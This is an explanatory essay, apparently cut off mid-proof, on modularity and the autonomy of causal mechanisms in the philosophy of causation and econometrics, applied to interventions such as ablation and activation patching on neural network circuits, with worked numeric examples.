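# Modularity and the autonomy of causal mechanisms: what the requirement says and which version a neural network circuit needs

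## Causal models, interventions and neural network circuits: the background

In the philosophy of causation, modularity is the requirement that changing one causal mechanism in a system leave the others unchanged. The name comes from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they restated an argument that connects the requirement with the causal Markov condition, a principle about which variables in a causal system are statistically independent of which others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses much the same idea by calling mechanisms "autonomous", a word from econometrics. The requirement matters to anyone who learns how a thing works by interfering with it, which now includes researchers who study neural networks by overwriting parts of their computation and watching what happens to the output.

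### Structural equations and graphs

A causal model begins with variables, quantities that can take different values. The encyclopedia entry *Causal Models* (2018) introduces them with a gas grill. Cut down to two equations, and with error terms added, the example looks like this:

Flame = Gas level × Igniter + U₁

Doneness = Flame × Meat on + U₂

Gas level and Flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and Doneness runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Igniter is 1 if someone presses it, and Meat on is 1 if there is meat on the grill. Each line is a structural equation, which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, so Doneness has two parents, Flame and Meat on. Gas level affects Doneness only through Flame, so it is not a parent. Parenthood depends on the choice of variables. If the modeller drops Flame, Gas level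 becomes a parent of Doneness.

The error terms U₁ and U₂ represent everything the model leaves out, such as the wind or the thickness of the steak. Flame and Doneness are both 3 if the gas is on high, someone has pressed the igniter, the meat is on and both error terms are zero.

A causal graph is a drawing of the same system, with an arrow from each parent to its child. It contains less information than the equations, since an arrow from Gas level to Flame does not show whether the gas level multiplies something, adds to something or acts in some other way.

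A causal equation can become false when it is rearranged, even if the algebra is correct. For example, the first equation can be rearranged to give the gas level as a function of the flame, but lighting a fire in the grill does not open the gas tap.

### Observing a value and setting it

Someone who sees a low flame on the grill learns that the gas is probably on low, but someone who makes the flame low by outside means, such as lighting kerosene, learns nothing about the gas. To represent the second case, the modeller replaces the first equation with Flame = 1 and leaves the second equation unchanged. Pearl writes this operation as do(Flame = 1). With the gas still on high, the new solution is Gas level 3, Flame 1, Doneness 1. The operation changes the effects of Flame but not its causes.

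The difference matters most when two variables share a cause. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings on storms. A storm is therefore more likely than usual when someone observes a low reading, so P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm). If someone instead pushes the needle down by hand, the reading no longer depends on the air pressure and the probability of a storm stays the same, so P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm).

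### Pearl's notion of intervention and Woodward's

Pearl defines an intervention as replacing an equation with a fixed value. The term "setting intervention" comes from *Causation and Manipulability*, an encyclopedia survey of theories that explain causation in terms of control. Pearl's definition includes the phrase "keeping all other mechanisms undisturbed", so he builds modularity into the idea of intervening. The definition does not require that any real process could carry out the replacement.

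This notion is hard to use to explain what it is for X to cause Y, because the mechanisms that have to stay undisturbed include any mechanism that leads from X to Y. To know that we had intervened on X, we would already need to know about the relation we set out to test.

Woodward's answer was to place conditions on whatever does the changing, which is represented by an intervention variable I. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) gives an early version of these conditions, and *Causation and Manipulability* gives a later version with four conditions. A drug trial makes the four easier to follow. X is whether a patient takes the drug, Y is whether the patient recovers, and I is a coin flip that assigns the patient to the drug or the control group.

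1. I must be the only cause of X. During the trial the coin alone settles who takes the drug. Education and health insurance, which ordinarily influence this, have to stop doing so.
2. I must not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving someone a pill can help recovery through the patient's expectations, which is the placebo effect, and recovery would then follow the coin even if the drug were useless. Researchers give the control group a dummy pill to deal with this.
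3. I must not itself have a cause that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. A doctor who ignored the coin and gave the drug to the strongest patients would violate this condition, since the patients' strength would influence both the assignment and the recovery.
4. I must leave every other cause of Y at the value it had, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure may change. Diet and nursing care may not.

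The 1997 version is much the same but adds the condition that I must not be correlated with the other causes of Y, again apart from those on the path from I through X to Y. Woodward added it because he doubted that every correlation has a causal explanation. If patients were assigned to groups by coin flips, the healthier ones could end up in one group by chance, and the trial would mislead even though nothing had caused the imbalance.

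Since most of these conditions refer to Y, a process can be an intervention on X with respect to one effect but not another. Suppose the trial has no dummy pill. Handing out the drug is then a poor intervention on drug-taking with respect to reported pain, because expectation alone can reduce the pain. It may still be a good intervention with respect to the concentration of the drug in the blood.

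This relativity lets Woodward avoid the circle. None of the four conditions presupposes that X causes Y, or that it does not. As he points out, requiring that any change I makes to Y go through X does not require that I change Y. An experimenter can therefore check the coin and the other causes of recovery before finding out whether the drug causes recovery. The account still explains causation in causal terms, as Woodward grants, so it will not satisfy critics who hoped to reduce causation to something else. It also does not mention human beings, so a natural process with the right causal history counts as an intervention.

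### Invariance, and why modularity matters

Woodward's other main idea is invariance. A relation is invariant under a range of interventions if it continues to hold when those interventions take place. His example of a failure is the statement "All the coins in my pocket are dimes", which becomes false if someone puts a penny in the pocket. The statement stays true when the weather changes, but that matters much less than whether it holds when a coin is added. Coulomb's law holds under the corresponding intervention. If an experimenter increases the charge on a wire, the same law still gives the electric field around it.

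Most useful relations lie somewhere between the coins and Coulomb's law. The grill's second equation might hold for every flame from low to high but fail for one hot enough to burn the meat to ash. So a claim of invariance is incomplete without the range over which the relation holds.

Modularity is invariance under interventions that alter some other mechanism. Without it, an experiment on one part of a system does not show what that part does in the intact system. Suppose every available way of overriding the grill's flame also changed how heat reaches the meat, so that each unit of flame cooked twice as much. An experimenter who set Flame to 1 would find Doneness at 2. The measurement would be accurate, but the experimenter would conclude that a low flame gives medium meat, when in the grill as it normally works it gives rare meat.

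### A neural network as a causal system

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. On a given input, each unit produces a number called its activation. The unit multiplies the activations of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1, a constant of 0, and incoming activations of 3 and 1, the sum is 5. A common nonlinear function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so the activation is also 5. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the input. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output.

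A neural network can readily be written as a set of structural equations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. The activations are the variables, and the weights are parameters, constants inside the functions f₁, f₂ and f₃. The equations have no error terms because the input and the intervention together determine every activation, so only the choice of inputs is random. Researchers can read these equations directly from the network, whereas people who study grills or economies have to guess at the equations.

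Causal models of a neural network describe causation inside its computation. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) explicitly cautions that treating a network as a causal model does not imply that the network has captured causes in the outside world.

Researchers look for circuits in language models that are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these models in a way that suits causal analysis. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in, so at any point the stream is the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing, and Elhage and colleagues think of it as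 a communication channel between the layers.

Transformers alternate between multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, made up of ordinary units like those just described, and layers of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. Each head does two separable things. It computes an attention pattern, which is the proportion of information to take from each token, and it computes what to copy from those tokens and how to write it at the destination. In the sentence "The Colosseum is in", a head at the word "in" might take most of its information from "Colosseum" and copy information about the landmark's location.

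Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads as independent and additive. This is true within a layer, where no head is a parent of another and their outputs are summed, but not across layers. An earlier head can affect what a later one does, because the later head reads from the residual stream, a sum that includes the earlier head's output. Some of these causal links will be weak. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that can have tens of thousands in a large model, and two heads that use separate parts of the stream need not interact.

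### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

The full computation graph, which contains every operation in a forward pass, is an exact causal model of the network, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, and so merely reproduce the architecture that the engineers designed.

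Researchers look instead for circuits, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as collections of components responsible for a particular behaviour. The paper adds that researchers do not usually claim to have found the smallest such collection. To explain a behaviour by a circuit, they give a circuit model, a much smaller causal model that names a few components and the role of each. In the paper's invented example, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", one neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize", and nothing else in the network matters. Real circuits are typically much messier, according to the paper.

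Researchers often infer a component's role by intervening on it and watching the effect on behaviour, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). Ablation, the bluntest such intervention, replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the input, usually zero or the component's average over many inputs. If the network then fails at the task, the component was involved in performing it. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for an activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) raises the further worry that zeros can push the network into states it never enters in ordinary use, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to what its components normally do.

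Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it took on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the network on the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites one activation with its saved value. If the score of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the component carries information about the landmark. The prompts share their language and grammar, so patching a component that processes only those will have no effect. Patching is therefore more selective than ablation, which might ruin the answer by removing such a component.

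Researchers use the terms "patching" and "ablation" loosely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) classes patching as a type of ablation, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda say that zero and mean ablation can count as patching techniques. Either way, the operation is a setting intervention, in which the experimenter replaces the equation for one activation with a fixed value and lets the rest of the network run. The command that overwrites the activation is also a good intervention variable in Woodward's sense, because it completely determines the activation's value and can affect the output only through that activation.

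Patching can go in two directions, which can give different results. In noising, the experimenter runs the network on "Nobel Peace" and overwrites activations with values from a prompt of random words. Overwriting either the head or the neuron spoils the answer, so both are necessary. In denoising, the experimenter runs the network on the random words and restores activations from "Nobel Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron also needs the word "Peace" and still receives a random word in its place. When either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, restoring one of them recovers it, but disrupting one of them has no visible effect.

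## Haavelmo's car throttle: where Pearl's autonomy of mechanisms comes from

Researchers who overwrite one activation and let the rest of a network run are using a procedure that economists devised in the 1940s to predict the effects of government policy. The procedure works only if the other relations in the system still hold after the change. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain which relations do.

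### A rule that works on one road

In Haavelmo's 1944 example, someone runs speed tests on a flat, dry road and finds an accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. The relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed. Haavelmo would not recommend it to a person who wanted to understand cars, because it doesn't explain how the car works inside and can stop holding as soon as any working part changes.

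Some invented numbers show why it breaks down. Suppose the engine pushes the car with 20 newtons of force for each per cent of throttle, and air and road push back with 10 newtons for each kilometre per hour. (Real resistance is not proportional to speed, but the simplification does no harm here.) The car reaches its top speed when the two forces are equal:

Push = 20 × Throttle

Resistance = 10 × Speed

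Push = Resistance

It follows that Speed = 2 × Throttle, so half throttle gives 100 km/h. The speed tests would reveal this rule. The 2 is 20 divided by 10, so it depends on both the engine and the resistance. On a hill that adds 400 newtons of resistance, half throttle gives only 60 km/h. On a flat road with a roof rack that doubles the resistance, it gives 50 km/h. The rule fails in both cases, but the engine still delivers 20 newtons for each per cent of throttle. If instead the engine wears out and delivers half the push, half throttle again gives 50 km/h, but the resistance equation still holds. A driver who knew only the rule could not tell whether the drop to 50 km/h came from a worn engine or a roof rack.

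In Haavelmo's terms, the rule has very little autonomy because it holds only while many other relations also hold, some of them temporary. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more, because they describe how some parts of the car work regardless of what happens in other parts. He used the term "confluent relation" for one derived by combining several others. A confluent relation is never more autonomous than the relations it combines, and it is usually less autonomous.

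Haavelmo also gave a rough measure of autonomy: the share of the system's conceivable structures, weighted by importance, in which a relation holds. In the car example, the engine may be sound or worn, the road flat or hilly, and the roof bare or loaded, which makes eight combinations. If all eight count equally, the rule Speed = 2 × Throttle holds in one, the engine equation in four, and the balance of push and resistance at top speed in all eight.

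The measure depends on which structures are on the list. Haavelmo accepted this and called autonomy a highly relative concept, because the equations of any system might follow from a more basic system that holds under more changes. For example, the engine equation summarizes the behaviour of fuel, valves and pistons. He concluded that finding autonomous relations is an art that takes intuition and factual knowledge.

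A good record doesn't prove that a relation is autonomous. A commuter who always drives the same flat road could rely on the throttle rule for years. Haavelmo also showed that a relation with little autonomy can fit the data very well. He imagined a demand equation in which purchases depend on a good's price and on people's incomes, each divided by the cost of living. If all three quantities happened to follow regular paths over time, a confluent equation may fit the record better than a straight-line approximation to the true one. An economist who used the confluent equation to predict the effect of a new price would get it wrong, because the new price would break the pattern that the fit depended on.

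### From Frisch to the deleted equation

Kawalec (2017), in *On the origin and meta-principles of causal inference*, traces the idea to Haavelmo's fellow Norwegian Ragnar Frisch. The word "autonomy" first appeared in print in Haavelmo's work, but he took the idea from a memorandum Frisch wrote in 1938, and its roots go back to a 1929 paper. Frisch's problem was that economic data come from a system in which all the relations hold at once, so statistics alone cannot separate them. In the car, likewise, every speed test satisfies both the engine equation and the resistance equation. Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer recount that Frisch explained the difference between structural and confluent relations at a 1936 meeting in Oxford, during the discussion of a paper by Haavelmo.

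Frisch wrote the 1938 memorandum, which an anthology later printed as *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1995), in response to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who had fitted equations to data on business cycles. Frisch thought Tinbergen's work was perhaps the most important advance in the field for years, but he denied that it tested theories of the business cycle. He complained that Tinbergen more or less took it for granted that the relations found by fitting curves were of the same kind as those in the theory.

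In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one speaker contrasted two senses in which economists used the word "autonomous". In Frisch's sense, a feature of the economy is autonomous if it stays the same when other things change. In the economist Tjalling Koopmans's sense, a relation is autonomous if a modeller can take it out of one model and insert it in another. Koopmans's sense is close to what an intervention requires, since the equations that an intervention leaves unchanged become part of a new model.

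Haavelmo had shown how to build that new model in 1943, in a paper that Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, regards as a turning point in the study of causation. A small version of his example, again with invented numbers, has three equations:

Consumption = 20 + 0.6 × Income

Investment = 20

Income = Consumption + Investment

The solution is an income of 100 and consumption of 80. Suppose the government decides to hold income at 120. Haavelmo kept the first two equations and added an adjustable term for government spending to the third. Consumption rises to 92, investment stays at 20, and the government has to spend the remaining 8.

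A prediction based on past data would be different. Consumption and investment both fluctuate for reasons that the model leaves out, and when consumption rises for such a reason, it raises income. If the two fluctuations are independent and equally large, the best-fitting line through the data has consumption rising by 0.8 for each unit of income. That line predicts consumption of 96 at an income of 120. The correct figure is 92, because consumption can no longer influence income once the government controls income.

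Pearl concludes from this that the causal meaning of the number 0.6 is local. It describes how consumption responds when someone sets income, and an economist can write it down without thinking about the other equations, though the statistical pattern in the data may depend on all of them. The point was still unsettled in 1992, when the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth argued over whether such coefficients mean anything, and each quoted Haavelmo against the other.

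In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist at the Cowles Commission, a research group in mathematical economics, worked out how to derive a causal order from a set of equations. The analyst first solves the smallest group of equations that can be solved without the others, then uses those values to solve for the remaining variables. On the grill, the analyst can solve for the flame from the gas level and the igniter without using the equation for the meat, so the flame comes before doneness in the causal order.

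Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified Haavelmo's procedure in 1960. Haavelmo had modified the equation for the variable that the government controls, but they "wiped out" that equation instead. In 1993 Pearl, and separately Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, applied the operation to causal graphs, where it means erasing every arrow that points into the controlled variable.

### Pearl's version and the circuit diagram

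For Pearl, each structural equation stands for a separate mechanism. In a setting intervention, as with the grill's flame, the analyst replaces one equation with a constant and solves the set again, with the error terms unchanged. In the income model, the analyst replaces Income = Consumption + Investment with Income = 120. Consumption is 92, as before, but the model no longer includes the 8 units of government spending. Pearl observes that Haavelmo was more interested in simulating how a government would carry out its policy. Replacing the equation gives only the consequences of an income of 120, however the government achieves it.

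Leaving a variable out of an equation is also a claim. The consumption equation has only income on its right-hand side, so it implies that if someone holds income at 120, consumption will be the same whether they set investment to 0 or to 50, and an experiment could refute this.

Pearl explained the strength of such models in a public lecture, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (1996), using an engineer's circuit diagram as an example. A small circuit might have two logic gates. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, combines inputs A and B. An OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, combines the result with a third input, C. If A is 1 and both B and C are 0, the circuit outputs 0.

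A table with eight rows could list the output for every combination of inputs, which would describe the circuit completely in normal use. The table doesn't show what happens if someone forces the wire between the gates to 1 or swaps the AND gate for an OR gate, but an engineer can work this out from the diagram. With the same inputs, either change makes the output 1. Pearl stressed that the circuit's designer need never have considered such changes. The diagram covers them because each gate is a mechanism that someone can change without changing the others. Pearl credited early economists with naming this property autonomy.

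The prediction still depends on the hardware. If the two gates shared a weak power supply, and forcing the wire to 1 left the OR gate with too little current, the output might stay at 0 and the diagram's prediction would be wrong.

### Autonomy by degree and by definition

Frisch and Haavelmo could say that the equation for the OR gate in this faulty circuit has limited autonomy, because it still holds after some changes elsewhere in the circuit but not after others. Pearl builds autonomy into the definition of a causal model, so an analyst may always replace one equation and keep the rest. If the real circuit does not behave as the modified model predicts, either the model is wrong, perhaps because it omits the power supply, or the analyst has used it to answer the wrong question.

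Pearl deals in the same way with a criticism of economic models. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that the large models of the 1960s and 1970s failed because their equations changed when policy did. Suppose the government raises income to 120 with a one-off payment, and households save most of it, so that the 0.6 in the consumption equation falls. On Pearl's view, the analyst should then ask about do(I), where I is the whole policy with its side effects, including the change in the consumption equation, rather than about do(Income = 120). Pearl makes the analyst responsible for choosing the right question.

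This keeps the mathematics simple, but the analyst has to know about the side effects beforehand and can't tell from the notation if one is missing. Haavelmo's graded notion of autonomy at least directs attention to the changes under which an equation still holds, as does Woodward's notion of invariance under a range of interventions. Pearl prefers to put every assumption inside the model. He asks why economists should estimate parameters if they must then rely on judgement to decide which of them will hold.

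### LeRoy's objection to changing the model

Some economists object to the deletion. LeRoy (2024), in *Reconsidering Causation*, argues that a causal analysis is coherent only if the model is independent of the intervention under study, whereas deletion produces a different model for each causal question. He would represent every intervention as a change in an external variable, whose value the model takes as given. The analyst adds such a variable if the model has no suitable one, then solves the same equations before and after the change and compares the results.

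LeRoy thinks that deletion goes wrong when an external variable affects the outcome by a second route. One of his examples is a family choosing between an expensive private university and a cheaper public one. The family's income influences the choice, and it also influences the student's later earnings directly. With a scholarship as another influence on the choice, and with invented numbers, the model might be:

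Education = Scholarship + Family income

Earnings = 2 × Education + 3 × Family income

Earnings rise by 2 if a larger scholarship raises Education by one unit, but by 5 if a higher family income does. The effect of a unit of Education on Earnings therefore depends on what raised Education. LeRoy calls causation "implementation neutral" if the effect is the same however the cause is changed. The effect differs here, so he says that Education causes Earnings only conditionally on family income, with a coefficient of 2.

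Deleting the first equation and setting Education directly also gives 2, because Family income does not change. LeRoy and Pearl therefore agree on the number in this example but disagree about how to describe it. LeRoy objects that deletion suppresses the dependence of earnings on family income. This is too strong, because deletion removes only the part of the dependence that runs through education. The term 3 × Family income remains in the second equation.

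Pearl's 2014 paper answers earlier critics, but the answer also applies to LeRoy. The deletion is hypothetical and defines what "the effect of setting X" means. Pearl separates this definition from the questions of how to estimate the effect and how to bring the change about. Someone who wants to know how a richer family would affect the student can set Family income instead, and the original equations give 5.

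LeRoy's method also assumes autonomy. The scholarship isolates the effect of education only because it appears in no equation except the one for education. Anyone who adds an external variable to one equation assumes that the other equations do not change with it. If they do change, LeRoy concludes that the model is misspecified, and Pearl could say the same. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that some devices have parts nobody can vary separately, which threatens both LeRoy's position and Pearl's.

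### Mechanisms that carry no information about each other

Machine-learning researchers, including Bernhard Schölkopf, often make a stronger assumption, called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It includes autonomy, which means that changing one mechanism must not change the others. It also requires that knowing one mechanism give no information about another.

The addition can help researchers guess the direction of causation without an experiment. Suppose X takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, and causes Y according to Y = X². The even spread of X doesn't reveal that the mechanism is squaring. The values of Y, however, crowd together near 0, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. Their density is 1/(2√Y), which is also the slope of √Y, the function that recovers X from Y. If Y caused X, this match between the spread of Y and the mechanism producing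 X would be a coincidence, so the better guess is that X is the cause.

Autonomy alone does not justify this inference, and mechanisms can be autonomous even when the stronger principle of independent causal mechanisms fails. A manufacturer that gives a car a powerful engine will usually give it large brakes as well, so measuring the brakes reveals something about the engine. A mechanic can still replace the brakes without changing the engine. Similarly, training adjusts all the weights of a neural network together, so what one component computes may be a good clue to what another computes. That would violate the stronger principle, but it would not prevent a researcher from altering one component without changing the other.

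## Two sets of equations with the same solutions: the equation-level and variable-level requirements

Observation alone does not show whether a set of equations describes autonomous mechanisms. Two sets can imply all the same observations but different results for an intervention. *Causation and Manipulability* gives an example with letters in place of numbers, which is easier to follow with numbers and an invented story about a farm.

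### Fertiliser, leaves and harvest

Let X be the amount of fertiliser on a plot of land, Y the growth of the leaves and Z the size of the harvest, all in arbitrary units. System one consists of a leaf equation and a harvest equation:

Y = 2X + U

Z = X + 3Y + V

Fertiliser makes the leaves grow, and the harvest depends on both the fertiliser and the leaves. The error term U covers everything else that affects the leaves, which for simplicity is just sunlight. V covers everything else that affects the harvest. Each is a departure from the average, so it can be negative.

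Since Y equals 2X + U, the harvest is also X + 3(2X + U) + V, or 7X + 3U + V. System two keeps the leaf equation but uses this form for the harvest:

Y = 2X + U

Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V

The algebra is correct, but as structural equations the two systems describe different plants. In system two, fertiliser and sunlight affect the harvest directly, and the leaves have no effect on it.

Both systems fit records of ordinary plots equally well. With one unit of fertiliser and average conditions, both give a leaf growth of 2 and a harvest of 7. With X = 2, U = 1 and V = −1, both give a leaf growth of 5 and a harvest of 16. The systems agree for every other combination of X, U and V, so they imply the same correlations among the three measured quantities.

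The error term W contains U, so plots with unusually leafy plants also tend to have harvests above what the fertiliser would predict. The same pattern would appear if sunlight acted directly on the harvest, so it is evidence against system two only if we already have reason to think that nothing outside the model affects both leaves and harvest.

The two systems predict different harvests once someone sets Y. Suppose a farmer strips the leaves from a plot with X = 1 and both U and V at 0. This replaces the leaf equation with Y = 0. In system one the harvest is 1 + 3 × 0 + 0 = 1. In system two the harvest equation does not contain Y, so the harvest is still 7. If system one is the true one, the farmer gets 1, and stripping the leaves has made system two's harvest equation false, although that equation should still hold after any change to the leaves.

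Shading the plot until U is −2 also brings leaf growth down to 0, but it can't show the farmer which system is right, because both then give a harvest of 1. In system one, shading is a proper intervention on the leaves with respect to the harvest, because sunlight affects the harvest only through the leaves. In system two it is not, because sunlight also affects the harvest by another route. To distinguish the systems, the farmer needs a way of changing the leaves that, in both systems, affects the harvest only through the leaves. Stripping them would work, provided the wounds themselves do no harm.

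### Level invariance

An equation is level invariant if it still holds when someone sets the variables on its right-hand side to new values. The term is Hausman and Woodward's, as Cartwright (2009) notes, and they held that such an equation is a true causal law.

The test is good at detecting equations that compute a cause from its effect. For example, the rearranged grill equation, which gives the gas level as a function of the flame, stops holding when someone sets the flame.

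Level invariance is less helpful in choosing between the two systems. Suppose again that system one is true. If the farmer doubles the fertiliser from 1 to 2 in average conditions, leaf growth goes from 2 to 4 and the harvest from 7 to 14, as Z = 7X + W predicts. Of the 7, the fertiliser contributes 1 directly and 6 through the leaves. For a farmer who will only ever change the fertiliser, 7 is the right coefficient. The equation is level invariant, but it stops holding when someone strips the leaves. Level invariance does not cover that case because leaf growth, Y, is not on the equation's right-hand side.

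If system two is true, however, system one's harvest equation fails the test for level invariance. The equation does have Y on its right-hand side, and it predicts a harvest of 1 after stripping, when the farmer would get 7.

In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, Cartwright proved that, for deterministic systems with linear equations, a true equation is causally correct if and only if it is invariant in all the variables on its right-hand side, whether someone sets them singly or in combination. The proof depends on six assumptions, one of which is that quantities are functionally related only if the relation follows from causal laws. One half of the result is, as she says, trivial, because she defines the interventions so that they leave causally correct equations of this kind in place. The substantive half shows that an equation with a wrong cause or a wrong coefficient cannot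 be invariant in everything on its right-hand side.

Cartwright's standard of correctness allows an equation to skip intermediate causes. A causally correct equation stays correct when we replace a cause with the function that gives it in terms of its own causes. This substitution produced Z = 7X + 3U + V from system one, so the equation is causally correct by her standard even if system one is true. She recognizes that such equations have limits. In her definition, setting the leaves removes both the law for the leaves and every law that traces an influence through them to something further on.

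So system two can be wrong even though each of its equations, taken alone, is causally correct. Z = 7X + W would be a good equation in a model that contained only fertiliser and harvest. The mistake is to use it in a model that also includes the leaves, Y, and to leave out the arrow from Y to Z. Excluding this mistake requires a condition on the whole set of equations.

### The equation-level requirement

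Hausman and Woodward (1999) proposed such a condition in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. Under this equation-level requirement, each variable must have some range of values such that setting it to any value in that range by intervention leaves every equation intact except the one that used to determine it. System one meets the requirement if the leaves do feed the harvest, but system two does not, because setting Y breaks the equation for Z.

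Level invariance is the part of the requirement that concerns variables on an equation's right-hand side. The rest concerns variables that do not appear in the equation. System two satisfies level invariance but not the rest of the requirement.

Woodward's 2003 book words the requirement slightly differently, under the label MOD. As Goodman-Wilson quotes it in *The Manipulated Mechanism* (2011), a system of equations is modular if each equation is invariant under some range of interventions and if, for each equation, there is a possible intervention that changes only that equation. This wording makes explicit that one such intervention per equation is enough. A farmer who poisons the roots while stripping the leaves has not refuted system one, because a more careful farmer might have left the harvest equation intact.

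The range is needed because hardly any equation, including the grill's, holds for all values. Evans and Shrapnel, in *The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation*, stress that modularity is therefore relative. They distinguish a relation's invariance under interventions from its stability, the range of background conditions over which it holds. A harvest equation could be invariant for any leaf growth from 0 to 10 and still be unstable because it fails in a drought. Modularity is also relative to the level of detail. As with the farmer who never measured leaves, a coarse set of variables can meet the requirement when a finer set with the same harvest equation does not.

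The requirement also has a probabilistic form, for cases where the error terms are unknown and a modeller can work only with distributions. Let S be the variable that someone sets and T any other variable. Woodward's version, which Goodman-Wilson quotes under the label PM, is:

P(T | parents of T) = P(T | parents of T, set S)

Once we know the values of T's parents, learning that someone has set S should make no difference to the probabilities for T. A companion principle, PLI, is the probabilistic form of level invariance. It requires the distribution of T to be the same whether its parents took their values naturally or by intervention:

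P(T | parents of T) = P(T | set parents of T)

To apply PM to the farm, suppose system one is true and U and V are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In system two, the harvest's only parent is fertiliser. Among ordinary plots with X = 1, the harvest is 11, 9, 5 or 3, each a quarter of the time. Stripping the leaves from such plots changes this distribution to 2 or 0, each half the time, so system two fails PM.

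In system one, the harvest has two parents. Among ordinary plots with X = 1 and Y = 3, the harvest is 11 or 9, each half the time. Now suppose the farmer takes plots with X = 1 and sets leaf growth to 3 by trimming some plants and grafting leaves on to others. The harvest is again 11 or 9, each half the time, so system one passes.

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, distinguishes two ideas that share that name. The first, which is close to the equation-level requirement, is that there could be another system with the same laws as the actual one, except that the law for one effect now sets it to a particular value. The second is that each effect in the actual system has a cause of its own, which an experimenter can use to change that effect without replacing any law. Sunlight is such a cause of leaf growth in system one but not in system two, which is why shading could not distinguish the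 two systems.

### The variable-level requirement

Later in the 1999 paper, Hausman and Woodward used a weaker condition, which they labelled MOD*. Goodman-Wilson quotes it in a form that, with S and T for the two variables, is as follows. For any two distinct variables, if S does not cause T, then

P(T and set S) = P(T) × P(set S)

The formula means that T is statistically independent of interventions on S. Suppose there is a storm on 20 per cent of days, and someone pushes a barometer's needle down on 10 per cent of days, chosen at random. Barometers do not cause storms, so a storm and a push should coincide on 2 per cent of days. That is 20 per cent of the days with a push, the same share as on other days. This is the variable-level requirement that, if S does not cause T, an intervention on S leaves the probability distribution of T unchanged.

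We can use this to test a model by taking "S does not cause T" to mean that no path of arrows in the model leads from S to T. System two fails the test because it has no path from leaves to harvest, but stripping the leaves changes the distribution of the harvest if system one is true.

Experimenters normally use the requirement in reverse. They intervene on S, see that the distribution of T has changed, and conclude that S causes T. Hausman and Woodward used this premise to argue for the causal Markov condition, which they regard as implicit in the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

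The variable-level requirement allows a cause to make no visible difference to its effect, since it applies only where there is no causation. Suppose fertiliser burns the crop, so that the true harvest equation is Z = −6X + 3Y + V. Each unit of fertiliser then adds 6 to the harvest through the leaves and takes away 6 directly, so changing the amount of fertiliser doesn't change the harvest. Ruling out such exact cancellations requires a separate assumption, usually called faithfulness, which Evans and Shrapnel discuss.

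Goodman-Wilson compares a simple version of the variable-level requirement with a companion principle, that a correlation between cause and effect survives an intervention on the cause. If the companion principle fails, an experimenter may overlook a real cause and draw too few arrows. If the variable-level requirement fails, the experimenter draws arrows for causal relations that do not exist, and every other arrow found by the same method becomes doubtful. He concludes that the second failure is far more harmful.

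In his ranking, a missing arrow counts only as a gap in knowledge. That is reasonable for a list of known causes, but less so for a set of structural equations, where leaving a variable out of an equation is a prediction. System two's only fault is a missing arrow, yet a farmer relying on it would strip the leaves and expect a harvest of 7.

### From the equation-level requirement to the variable-level one

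Hausman and Woodward's equation-level requirement implies the variable-level one if the system is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, and if the intervention leaves the error terms undisturbed. Suppose that S does not cause T, and that someone sets S to a value within the range for which the equation-level requirement holds.

1. Collect T and every variable from which a path of arrows leads to T. S is not in this group, because S is a different variable from T and does not cause it.
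2. If a variable is in the group, so are its parents, because a path from the variable to T can be extended backwards to include them. The equations for the group therefore contain only variables in the group and their error terms.
3. Since there are no loops, these equations can be solved in order, starting with the variables that have no parents and ending with T. The result is an equation T = g(U₁, U₂, …), in which g is some function and the U's are the error terms of the group.
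4. Now set S. By the equation-level requirement, the only equation that changes is the one for S, which is outside the group. So T is still the same function g of the same error terms.
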